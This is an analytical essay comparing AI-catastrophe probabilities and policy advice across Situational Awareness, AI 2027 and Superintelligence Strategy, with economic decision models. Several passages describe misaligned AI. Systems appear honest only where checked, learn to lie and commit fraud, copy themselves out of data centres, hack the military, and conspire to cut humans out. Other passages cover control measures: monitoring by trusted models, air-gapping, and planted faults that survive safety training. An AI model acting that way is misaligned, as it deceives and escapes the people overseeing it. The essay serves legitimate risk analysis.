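# AI catastrophe: the probabilities three sets of authors state and the policies they recommend

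## Three works and what their authors' probabilities measure

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent loss of control over the future. The term began as shorthand on internet forums and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several eminent researchers began to warn of the risks. Many people who state a p(doom) also publish advice for governments and AI companies. Three works published between June 2024 and April 2025 give reason to check whether such advice follows from the probability, with people recommending a slowdown if they think catastrophe is likely and continued development if they don't. Their authors all think that superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could arrive soon, but they respond to that prospect in quite different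 ways.

The earliest of the three works is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays dated June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to make AI systems that are much smarter than people follow human intentions. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, as reported in The New Atlantis article *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company saw this as leaking sensitive information. He then founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly what a capable person can do across most mental work. He writes for readers outside the "few hundred people" who, he thinks, understand what is coming, and he opens his announcement of the series by complaining that "virtually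 nobody is pricing in" the change. He estimates a low probability of catastrophe, and his main recommendation is that the United States and its allies secure their AI laboratories against espionage and reach superintelligence before China does.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, a story with dated events about how AI might develop over the following years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander reworked the prose. They published it in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. It has two endings, which the AI Futures Project describes in *Our first project* as AI takeover and "utopia (sort of)". The authors recommend neither ending, calling the text "not a recommendation or exhortation", and say their goal is predictive accuracy. Many readers took it as advice anyway. The critic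 who wrote *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* complains that people read it as a warning about competition with China, and points to an interview in which JD Vance, the US vice president, indicated that he had read it. The same team recommended a policy in *AI 2040* (2026), where they also estimated the risk under each alternative.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* mainly for policymakers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI when the paper came out (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #49*). They released it on 7 March 2025 and revised it in April. They propose deterrence instead of a race or a moratorium. They argue that states should expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance through superintelligence, a condition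 they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They also recommend that states keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and build up their own economic and military strength.

### The danger the authors have in mind

Superintelligence requires both breadth and better-than-human ability. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. Nor does a system that only matches a good professional in every field. All three sets of authors give some weight to the idea that AI could move quickly from matching professionals in every field to far surpassing them.

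The mechanism is an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors measure the speedup with what they call an AI R&D progress multiplier. A company has a multiplier of 1.5 if, with AI help, it makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without it. Better AI systems raise the multiplier, which lets the company build still better systems sooner. The leading company in their story, the fictional OpenBrain, has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 by January 2027.

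The multiplier applies only to algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability, which the authors estimate account for about half of current progress. Returns also still diminish. If the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year and the multiplier then jumps to 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers run out of improvements to find. That would still be five to ten years of ordinary progress in weeks. Aschenbrenner describes a similar compression, with hundreds of millions of AGIs doing a decade of algorithmic work in a year or less.

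Speed matters because of misalignment, which is when an AI system has aims or behaviour that its developers did not intend. A company trains a very large neural network, first to predict text and then to produce the kind of response the company wants, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. The company can write down the principles it would like the system to follow and train towards them, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors stress that it cannot check afterwards whether the training worked. It can only watch how the system behaves, and a system firmly committed to honesty would pass the same tests as one that has learned to be honest only where an evaluator can check.

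The extreme case is a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended aims gain control that humans cannot win back. An intelligence explosion would make this harder to prevent, since developers would have little time to find a fault in a weaker system before a much stronger one replaced it. Aschenbrenner calls controlling such systems an unsolved but solvable problem and thinks failure "could easily be catastrophic". Hendrycks and colleagues treat loss of control as one of three threats, along with rival states and rogue actors. A virus that terrorists design with AI, or a permanent dictatorship that relies on perfectly obedient AI, could also count as an existential catastrophe without any misalignment.

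### What a single percentage leaves out

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios) defines p(doom) as a best guess, and adds that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) wants people who work on these risks to drop the term, partly because it can refer to death within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after the arrival of AGI or of superintelligence. A usable figure needs a defined outcome and time span, and stated assumptions about whether someone builds superintelligence and what governments and companies do about it.

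A probability of doom depends heavily on which outcomes it includes. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave unusually detailed probabilities in 2023, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows how they fit together. He gave 22 percent to an AI takeover, but only 11 percent to most humans dying because of one. He gave another 9 percent to most humans dying for other reasons connected with AI, such as a more destructive war, and 15 percent to humanity ruining its prospects in some further way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia. Takeover, the other deaths and the other ruined futures add up to 46 percent, his probability that humanity "has somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. A journalist could reasonably report his p(doom) as 11, 22 or 46 percent, or as 20 percent, the total for most humans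 dying. Looser wordings, such as the chance that things go "horribly wrong", are open to even more interpretations. A contributor to *Taboo P(doom)* points out that two people may also give the same number when one pictures humans "stripped for their atoms" and the other a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies.

People who repeat a probability can get its time span wrong. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 percent "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), an article about the misuse of such numbers, quotes him correctly but a few lines later restates the claim as destruction by 2030, which shortens the period by six years. The ten-year period Christiano gave in 2023 starts instead when somebody builds powerful AI, whenever that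 may be.

Some statements assume that superintelligence will be built. In September 2026 Christiano wrote that he expects humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). That prediction doesn't include the probability that they will build it. In the same week *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, without that condition. The conditional prediction isn't comparable with his 22 percent of 2023, so it doesn't show that he moved from 22 percent to near certainty. He may well have become more worried, but the two 2026 statements can't show by how much.

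When people state a probability of AI catastrophe, the assumption they most often leave out is what policy people will follow. Christiano's 2023 figures reflected his expectation that people would try to prevent a takeover. When a reader asked about a world in which nobody tried, he put the risk of takeover by human-built AI systems at about 50 percent, compared with 15 percent in his overall forecast. He also doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent situation, since companies would fix some faults just to make their products work. Some people in the field prefer to think in conditional terms. One commenter in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* describes constantly estimating the risk given, for example, that a responsible company leads its rivals by three years. A conditional risk of this kind is the probability of catastrophe if people follow a given policy, while an overall forecast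 averages over everything they might do.

### One forecaster, several answers

A hypothetical example shows how much wording can change the probability a forecaster states. In 2026, a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures that run to 2100. Governments keep to present policy in 50 of them and slow AI development in the other 50. Under present policy, someone builds superintelligence in 40 of the 50 futures, and a misaligned takeover follows in 20 of those 40. Under the slowdown, someone builds it in 25 of the 50, and a takeover follows in 5 of those 25. Of the 25 takeovers in total, 10 kill everyone, and 4 of those 10 happen by 2036. To keep the arithmetic simple, the forecaster assumes there is no other route to catastrophe.

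| What an interviewer asks for | Futures that count | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI by 2036 | 4 of 100 | 4% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Misaligned takeover by 2100 | 25 of 100 | 25% |
| Misaligned takeover by 2100, if someone builds superintelligence | 25 of 65 | 38% |
| The same, if present policy also continues | 20 of 40 | 50% |

She holds the same beliefs in the top row and the bottom one. Her overall forecast of 25 percent also depends heavily on what she expects governments to do. Her conditional risk of takeover by 2100 is 40 percent under present policy (20 of 50 futures) and 10 percent under the slowdown (5 of 50). If she became certain that governments would adopt the slowdown, her overall forecast would fall from 25 percent to 10 percent, even if she learned nothing new about AI.

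### Where people who work on AI safety put the number

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leading people in AI safety and related fields. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine attendees let them publish their answers. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. Nine people answered 70 percent or more.

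This is a broad outcome over a long period, with no assumption about superintelligence or policy, so it is closest to the invented forecaster's 25 percent answer. The organisers' wording does not mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the further effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

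The sample is skewed towards people who already think the risk is serious, because that belief tends to be why they enter the field. A critic of the survey also objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook. AI researchers in general gave much lower answers when the research group AI Impacts surveyed them in 2023, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. They may have become more worried since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though that is a policy preference and not a probability.

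High estimates did not consistently match priorities at the summit either. Respondents rated whether the field should put more or less effort into preventing misaligned takeover on a scale from −2 to +2, and their average was −0.14. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on stopping people from using AI to seize power.

### Whose probability it is

These numbers are guesses, not measurements. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put his own figure at 10 to 20 percent, is quoted by Axios as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Shendruk objects that a percentage lends scientific authority to a hunch, which seems right. The objection rules out learning the true risk by averaging the hunches, but it matters less when comparing what people believe with what they recommend, because a sincere guess still shows what someone believes.

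But a personal probability is the belief of the author who states it, not a claim of the co-written text. The distinction matters most for *AI 2027*, because readers may infer a probability from its vivid story. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the authors disagreed about when the intelligence explosion would happen. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, and Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Lifland said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they had tried to depict what they thought most likely on the large questions, including misalignment, but had to fill in details they knew were improbable. He recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the AIs have in the story. Readers can infer from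 this which way the authors leaned on misalignment, but they can't infer a percentage, and certainly not Kokotajlo's.

Hendrycks gave a high personal probability in 2023, more than a year before he published with Schmidt and Wang. Co-authoring the paper did not commit Schmidt or Wang to that estimate. Aschenbrenner wrote alone, so his estimate can't be mistaken for a co-author's, but the report still needs to give its date, the outcome it refers to and the time span it covers.

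## How a probability of catastrophe bears on the choice to race or slow down

The forecaster who imagined 100 futures put the risk of a takeover at 40 percent under present policy and 10 percent under a slowdown. These figures alone don't settle what she should recommend, because she assumed that governments would keep to the slowdown once they had chosen it. In practice, a rival may cheat or a later administration may withdraw, and the world could then be in more danger than if nobody had slowed down. For instance, the most careful developer might have lost its lead, the time by which it was ahead of its nearest rival.

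### How likely a slowdown must be to hold

Let R be the probability of catastrophe under a race, S the probability under a slowdown that holds, B the probability under a slowdown that breaks down, and q the chance that the slowdown holds. R, S and B must all refer to the same outcome and the same period. Anyone who chooses the slowdown accepts a risk of qS + (1 − q)B, so slowing is better when

qS + (1 − q)B < R, or equivalently q > (B − R) / (B − S).

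The second form assumes that a successful slowdown is safer than a race and a failed slowdown is more dangerous than a race (S < R < B). If a successful slowdown were no safer than a race and a failed one were more dangerous, nobody should try to slow down. If even a failed slowdown were safer than a race, people should try to slow down however likely they were to fail.

B − R is what a breakdown costs, in percentage points of risk, and R − S is what success gains. The two add up to B − S, so the threshold for q is the cost as a share of cost and gain together. Three invented sets of beliefs show how much it can vary:

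| Beliefs | R | S | B | q must exceed | Risk from slowing if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is very dangerous and a slowdown would help a lot | 70% | 30% | 75% | 11% | 52.5% |
| Racing is fairly safe and a breakdown could let a hostile rival win | 5% | 2% | 15% | 77% | 8.5% |
| Racing is very dangerous and a slowdown would barely help | 70% | 68% | 75% | 71% | 71.5% |

In the top row, a slowdown is worth trying even if it will probably fail, because failure adds 5 percentage points of risk and success removes 40. The person in the middle row counts a hostile rival's victory as a catastrophe and thinks a failed slowdown would make that much more likely, so they should race unless they are quite confident the slowdown would hold. The person in the bottom row has the same 70 percent estimate as the one in the top row, but needs to be almost as confident that the slowdown would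 hold as the person at 5 percent. They might think nobody will learn to align superintelligence in the extra time a slowdown could realistically provide.

A low estimate can also favour slowing. With R at 5 percent, S at 1 percent and B at 5.5 percent, the threshold is again 11 percent.

The risk of catastrophe from racing, R, limits how much a slowdown can change the risk. If R is 5 percent, a slowdown can remove at most 5 percentage points, while one that breaks down could in principle add up to 95. If R is 70 percent, the limits are 70 points removed and 30 added. A high estimate of R is therefore some reason to expect a person to support slowing down when their other beliefs are unknown, but a weak reason once they have said what they think of alignment research, verification and China.

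A published p(doom) is usually an overall forecast, not R. Someone who expects an effective slowdown could therefore state a low p(doom) and still think a race would be disastrous.

The inequality also describes a choice that a single company or country may not have. If its rivals will race whatever it does, slowing down alone is unlikely to bring about a lasting slowdown. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this problem by assuming that a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it. The risk is therefore part of each competitor's payoff but cancels out when they decide when to deploy, so even a very large risk doesn't deter anyone from racing. That result depends on the harm being equal, and a developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has a further reason to race. When rivals will race regardless, an author might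 think racing is terrible for the world and still advise one country to do it.

### Outcomes, delays and partial measures

The inequality treats all catastrophes as equally bad, which few people believe. Suppose a rival's victory accounts for 12 of the 15 points in the middle row's B, and the person thinks such a victory is half as bad as extinction. Those 12 points then count as 6, B becomes 9, and the threshold falls from 77 to 57 percent. The threshold would rise for someone who thinks a permanent foreign dictatorship is worse than extinction.

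It also ignores timing. Superintelligence that goes well might cure diseases, and people who are alive now could die before it arrives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In his forum post of the paper, he writes that he set aside the aim of minimising existential risk, and that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. A reader who cares mainly about whether humanity has a long future could accept his calculations and still want to wait.

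Governments also have more options than simply racing or slowing down. They could delay one dangerous system by three months, cap the computing power used for the largest training runs, or pay for more safety research without slowing anything. Each option has its own S, B and q. A short delay might be easy to keep to but do little good, while a ten-year halt might do much more good if it held but be much harder to enforce.

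### When faster growth lowers the risk

So far S has been below R, meaning that a slowdown makes people safer if everyone keeps to it. The opposite can happen in an economic model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024). In *Existential Risk and Growth*, they study whether faster technological progress in general makes people more or less likely ever to cause an existential catastrophe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model starts from a hazard rate, δ, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. In the simplest version, it depends only on the level of technology, A. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the probability of survival is e raised to minus that total. They then add up the same risk by level of technology instead of by date. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time society spends there, so passing through it twice as fast halves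 its contribution. If some stage of technology carries a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, spending twenty years there brings a risk of nearly 10 percent, and spending ten years brings about 5 percent.

Faster growth helps only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and falls fast enough for its total over time to be finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain in the long run, with or without a burst of faster growth. Stopping forever at any level of technology with a positive hazard also makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a world that a shock returns to its 1924 state. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one standoff would presumably end in catastrophe.

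To explain why the hazard might fall, they add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. Technology makes an amount A of consumption possible, people consume a share x of it, and the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where δ̄ is a constant. Because α is positive, better technology is more dangerous if people make no extra sacrifice. Because β is larger than α, they can lower the hazard by keeping their consumption where it is and devoting all further growth to safety. The condition that β exceeds 1 gives safety efforts diminishing returns.

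While society is poor, the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so the planner cuts x and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that grows and then shrinks as countries develop. Long-run survival is possible in the model only if γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines, is above 1. In that case, faster growth helps because society spends less time in dangerous conditions and because the prospect of a richer future justifies more caution now.

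In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's worked example, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and growth is 2 percent a year, which gives a 65 percent chance of survival over all future time. An instant jump of ten years' progress lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by roughly 0.7 percentage points. The remaining 35 percent follows from parameters they chose for illustration and covers every dangerous technology people might ever develop, so it is not Aschenbrenner's p(doom).

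The model doesn't transfer easily to a race for superintelligence. In the model, all technology speeds up together, whereas a race speeds up AI in particular, possibly ahead of alignment research and the institutions that could regulate it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the difference with an example in which some protection improves only as time passes, however fast technology advances. Speeding up the dangerous technology can then reduce the chance of survival from above zero to zero.

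Their main result also concerns danger from having a technology, but misalignment looks more like danger from introducing one. They account for this second kind of danger by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Without any policy response, faster progress lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, raises it if ζ is above 1, and doesn't change it if ζ is 1. A value of 1 is like Russian roulette, where each pull of the trigger is equally dangerous however long the player waits. If rushing leaves developers less time to find faults in one AI system before they build the next, ζ is probably above 1.

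A good policy response can make acceleration safe under a wider range of conditions. In the model, this happens partly because one sacrifice protects against several dangers at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a different hazard function, which depends on AI capability, the pace of progress and how much safety knowledge has accumulated. As calibrated, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. If that year came before all the danger, it would cut a 75 percent risk to about 39 percent. The 0.36 is an assumption, and extra time might not help that much, but the calculation shows that S can be far below R if safety takes time to learn.

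Another weak point is the assumption that policy is optimal, even if the planner cares little about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result. Companies and countries racing each other are a plausible example of bad policy. In the 2020 version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, consumption drives the risk. According to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. In the 2024 model, the hazard depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this model withstands his criticism.

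Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the model supports. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* discusses the model alongside *Situational Awareness* and ends by warning that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say in the abstract of a revised version that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". AI progress could still be too fast, and the result does not show whether it is now.

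### How much risk the benefits could justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, also assumes that extra consumption matters less as people get richer, but he reaches much more cautious conclusions about AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), he supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year and carries some risk of killing everyone. He first treats this risk as annual. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, so running the AI for another year is worthwhile only if the growth it brings is more than six times the risk of extinction. It is worthwhile at a risk of 1 percent a year, when growth is ten times the risk, but at 2 percent growth is only five times the risk, so society should stop at once.

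How long society should run the AI at an annual extinction risk of 1 percent depends on γ. If γ is 1 (log utility), it should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, for a total risk of 4 percent.

Jones then treats extinction as a one-time risk that people take when they adopt AI, and calculates the largest risk worth taking. He compares adoption with a world without the AI, where annual growth is 2 percent and 1 percent of people die each year.

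| How fast the value of extra consumption falls | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much good more consumption can do. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, since they are the same kind of benefit that extinction would take away. A person with γ at 2 who puts the risk at 10 percent should therefore reject AI that only makes people richer, but accept AI that carries the same risk and also doubles their life expectancy.

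These cutoffs may well be too high. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. He also compares using AI with never using it, and notes that it may be best to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. After he corrected an error in the code in August 2025, the best choice in some cases was to pause for a time.

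Jones disagrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner less than their conclusions suggest. Jones assumes that a world without AI carries no existential risk, so any risk from AI adds to the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the world is already dangerous and could remain so if technology stood still. People who worry mostly about nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and expect AI to help prevent them, have some reason to use the second assumption. Jones's assumption is closer to the view of someone who thinks AI is by far the largest danger.

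Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that somebody will build the AI. He starts from the $10 million at which US agencies value a life, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In his baseline case, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even with no weight on future generations.

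That result depends heavily on whether the spending works. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged a little over 8 percent of GDP. Gilson (2026) reports that it was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or little could reduce it. A 1 percent risk can justify an enormous effort if the effort would succeed. The same reasoning applies to R − S, the amount of risk that a successful slowdown would remove.

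### Different reasons for expecting to survive

People can also agree on a p(doom) and disagree about why it isn't higher. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research that would make it that powerful. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would do so. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail, so its probability is the product of four probabilities of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier protections have failed. The paper's estimates cover the next few thousand years and don't count a loss of political control alone as doom, so they aren't directly comparable with most others.

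One of Cappelen and colleagues' imaginary forecasters gives a 10 percent chance to scientific barriers, 20 percent to a ban, 50 percent to harmless goals and 40 percent to oversight. The chances of failure are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to a p(doom) of 21.6 percent. A second forecaster who gave 50 percent to a ban and 20 percent to harmless goals, but agreed on the other two, would reach the same p(doom). If a campaign could make a ban 10 percentage points more likely, and a research programme could do the same for harmless goals, the first forecaster would expect the research to lower p(doom) by 4.3 points and the campaign by 2.7. The second would expect the reverse. Both might still favour the same project if it could achieve much more than the other, and Cappelen and colleagues say that the best strategy depends partly on how far people can change each probability.

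The policies can also conflict. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is one of the more plausible routes to a ban, so preventing accidents could make a ban less likely. They imagine a safety technology that saves a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, developers carry on, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. This view gives some reason to hold companies liable after an accident instead of licensing their products beforehand, though Cappelen and colleagues accept that an accident's direct harm can be reason enough to prevent it. Someone who puts their hope in oversight would want to prevent accidents in any case.

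They add that if all four protections are going to fail, people should at least try to make AI progress take longer. The person who puts the risk at 70 percent under a race and 68 percent under a slowdown has little reason to slow down based on the inequality alone. But if a slowdown postponed the catastrophe by twenty years, most people would think those years worth having.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that conditional risks may be more useful than an overall forecast for choosing between strategies. The AI 2027 team published some conditional risks, but most authors give a single number, so readers have to infer the rest from what they write about rivals, verification and alignment. A policy fits an author's estimate if plausible values of S, B and q make it the better choice. This test is lenient because it checks only whether the beliefs are consistent, not whether they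 are true, but an author could still fail it. Suppose an author puts the risk of a race at 70 percent, thinks a slowdown would halve it, and gives the slowdown a 60 percent chance of holding. Even if a breakdown made catastrophe certain, slowing down would carry a 61 percent risk, so a recommendation to race would need a reason other than the probability of catastrophe.

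## Situational Awareness: a low estimate and a call to win the race

Aschenbrenner has put the probability of catastrophe low, and he wants the United States to reach superintelligence first. But he gave that estimate a year before he published "Situational Awareness", when he was less sure that AI would transform the world at all. The dangers he describes in the essay sound considerably worse than the estimate suggests.

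### Five percent over twenty years

In 2023 Aschenbrenner published *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a blog post complaining that hardly anyone was working seriously on how to control AI systems smarter than people. He estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. He was still optimistic, and in a footnote he wrote that he "might" put existential risk from AI (extinction or something similarly bad) at about 5 percent over the next 20 years, which he called "incredibly high".

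The 20 years run to about 2043. He doesn't say whether a permanent worldwide dictatorship would count, although he writes in another footnote that global authoritarianism especially worries him. The figure is an overall forecast, so it allows for the efforts he expected people to make. He compared the mood of early 2023 with that of February 2020, when almost nobody in America took covid seriously, and pointed out that within weeks the whole country had locked down.

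The estimate also allows for the chance that the dangerous systems never arrive. In the same footnote, Aschenbrenner says he is much less certain about AGI than most people around him. He thought AI was more likely to automate 90 percent of work than all of it, and that only full automation would have unparalleled consequences. He had changed his mind by June 2024, when he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in Situational Awareness and stated flatly that people would have built superintelligence by the end of the decade.

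That change is a reason not to quote the 5 percent as if it came from the essay. Suppose that in 2023 Aschenbrenner gave full automation a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2043, and thought nearly all the risk lay there. His 5 percent would then have meant a 20 percent risk if it did arrive. If he gave it a 50 percent chance, the risk on arrival would have been 10 percent. Someone who held either view and then became almost certain that superintelligence was coming should have raised their overall forecast to between 10 and 20 percent. Both starting probabilities are invented, and Aschenbrenner may have grown more hopeful about alignment after a year of working on it, so this is not an estimate of his p(doom) in 2024.

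He gives no new probability of catastrophe in the *Situational Awareness* chapters on alignment, China and the government's role, or in the conclusion, and he doesn't appear to have published one since. In the alignment chapter, *Superalignment*, he writes "I am not a doomer" and adds that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest AI risk. He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and dangers nobody has thought of yet, and he thinks superintelligence might let authoritarians rule for billions of years. So even if he thinks a misaligned takeover is unlikely, his total probability of existential catastrophe could be much higher.

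### The plan for muddling through

When Aschenbrenner wrote, developers steered their systems mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a system's answers, and training makes the system give more answers like the ones they rated highly. This stops working once the raters can't judge the answers. His example is a system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A rater can't tell whether the code contains a security hole, and so can't mark it down for one.

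He expects this to coincide with a riskier kind of training, in which systems learn long tasks by trial and error. If a company trains an AI to run a business and make money, the AI may well learn to lie and commit fraud because these are often profitable. Developers would want to add constraints such as "don't lie" and "don't break the law", but they don't yet know how to do this with a system much smarter than they are.

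In the first of his plan's two steps, developers align systems that are somewhat smarter than people. He thinks the first systems able to automate AI research will be like this, superhuman at coding and mathematics but perhaps worse than people at planning. He compares supervising them to a bright high school student supervising someone with a PhD, and says that with true superintelligence the supervisor would be more like a first grader.

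He relies on several techniques for this step. Judging work is easier than producing it, so teams of experts could catch a good deal of bad behaviour even in systems a little smarter than themselves. AI assistants could help by pointing out the one suspicious line in a million. He also hopes that a system's honesty on questions people can check will carry over to questions they can't. He and his colleagues at OpenAI had studied this by having a small model supervise a larger one. They found that the larger model made up some of the gap between the two, but certainly not all of it.

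He also wants developers to study how their systems work internally. He doubts that anyone will fully reverse-engineer a superhuman neural network, but thinks researchers could build something like a lie detector from its internal activity. Early AGIs might also reason in written English, which people could read. Finally, he wants developers to plant faults in their own systems to test whether safety training removes them. Early experiments found that such faults can survive it.

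In the second step, once developers trust the somewhat-superhuman systems, they run millions of copies as alignment researchers to work out how to align the next, smarter generation. Aschenbrenner sees no way for people to align a vastly superhuman system directly, so the plan depends on whether developers can believe the automated researchers' findings. He wants extremely high confidence in the alignment methods before each further tenfold increase in effective computing power, and he thinks companies should be willing to devote a large share of their computing power to alignment research to reach that confidence.

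Since alignment may fail anyway, he adds other defences. Developers would keep the systems in a data centre with no outside connection, use trusted AI models to monitor untrusted ones, and remove chemistry and biology from the training data to make weapons harder to design. They would also delay using the training methods most likely to give the systems long-term goals. He expects these measures to leave more room for mistakes on the way to superintelligence, but not to contain a true superintelligence.

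Aschenbrenner gives the first step "a pretty reasonable shot" at working. In a footnote he calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", but says it may be the only one available. He was harsher in 2023 about much the same approach, which he described as the AI companies' best guess. They would push human feedback as far as it would go, then get AI systems to help with the research. He wrote then that this was the closest thing to a plausible plan, but that it ought to be Plan B or Plan E. By 2024 more experiments had encouraged him, but nobody had come up with a better plan.

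### An intelligence explosion in under a year

Aschenbrenner thinks developers could manage all this if AI improved gradually and they insisted on rigorous testing. But he fears the transition from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman systems might take less than a year.

Methods that worked at the start of that year would stop working before anyone had time to learn how they fail. The stakes would rise just as fast. A misbehaving chatbot embarrasses its maker, but a superintelligence's first serious failure might be to copy itself out of the data centre and hack the military. Automated researchers would fit a decade of redesign into the year, leaving the systems unrecognisable. He is nearly certain that the final ones would not think in readable English, so developers would lose one of their best ways of catching a scheming AI at about the time they most needed it.

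Situational Awareness describes a hypothetical case of the decisions developers would face during an intelligence explosion. A test catches the AI doing something bad, and the developers adjust the training until it stops. Their automated researchers report that everything looks fine, but nobody quite trusts them. Then news arrives that China has stolen the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and started an intelligence explosion of its own.

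Aschenbrenner sees no particular reason why superintelligences would keep obeying humans in the long run unless people solve alignment, and he thinks it quite possible that the systems would conspire to cut humans out. In his view, no AI company had shown much willingness to give anything up for safety, and people were counting far too much on luck.

### What Aschenbrenner recommends

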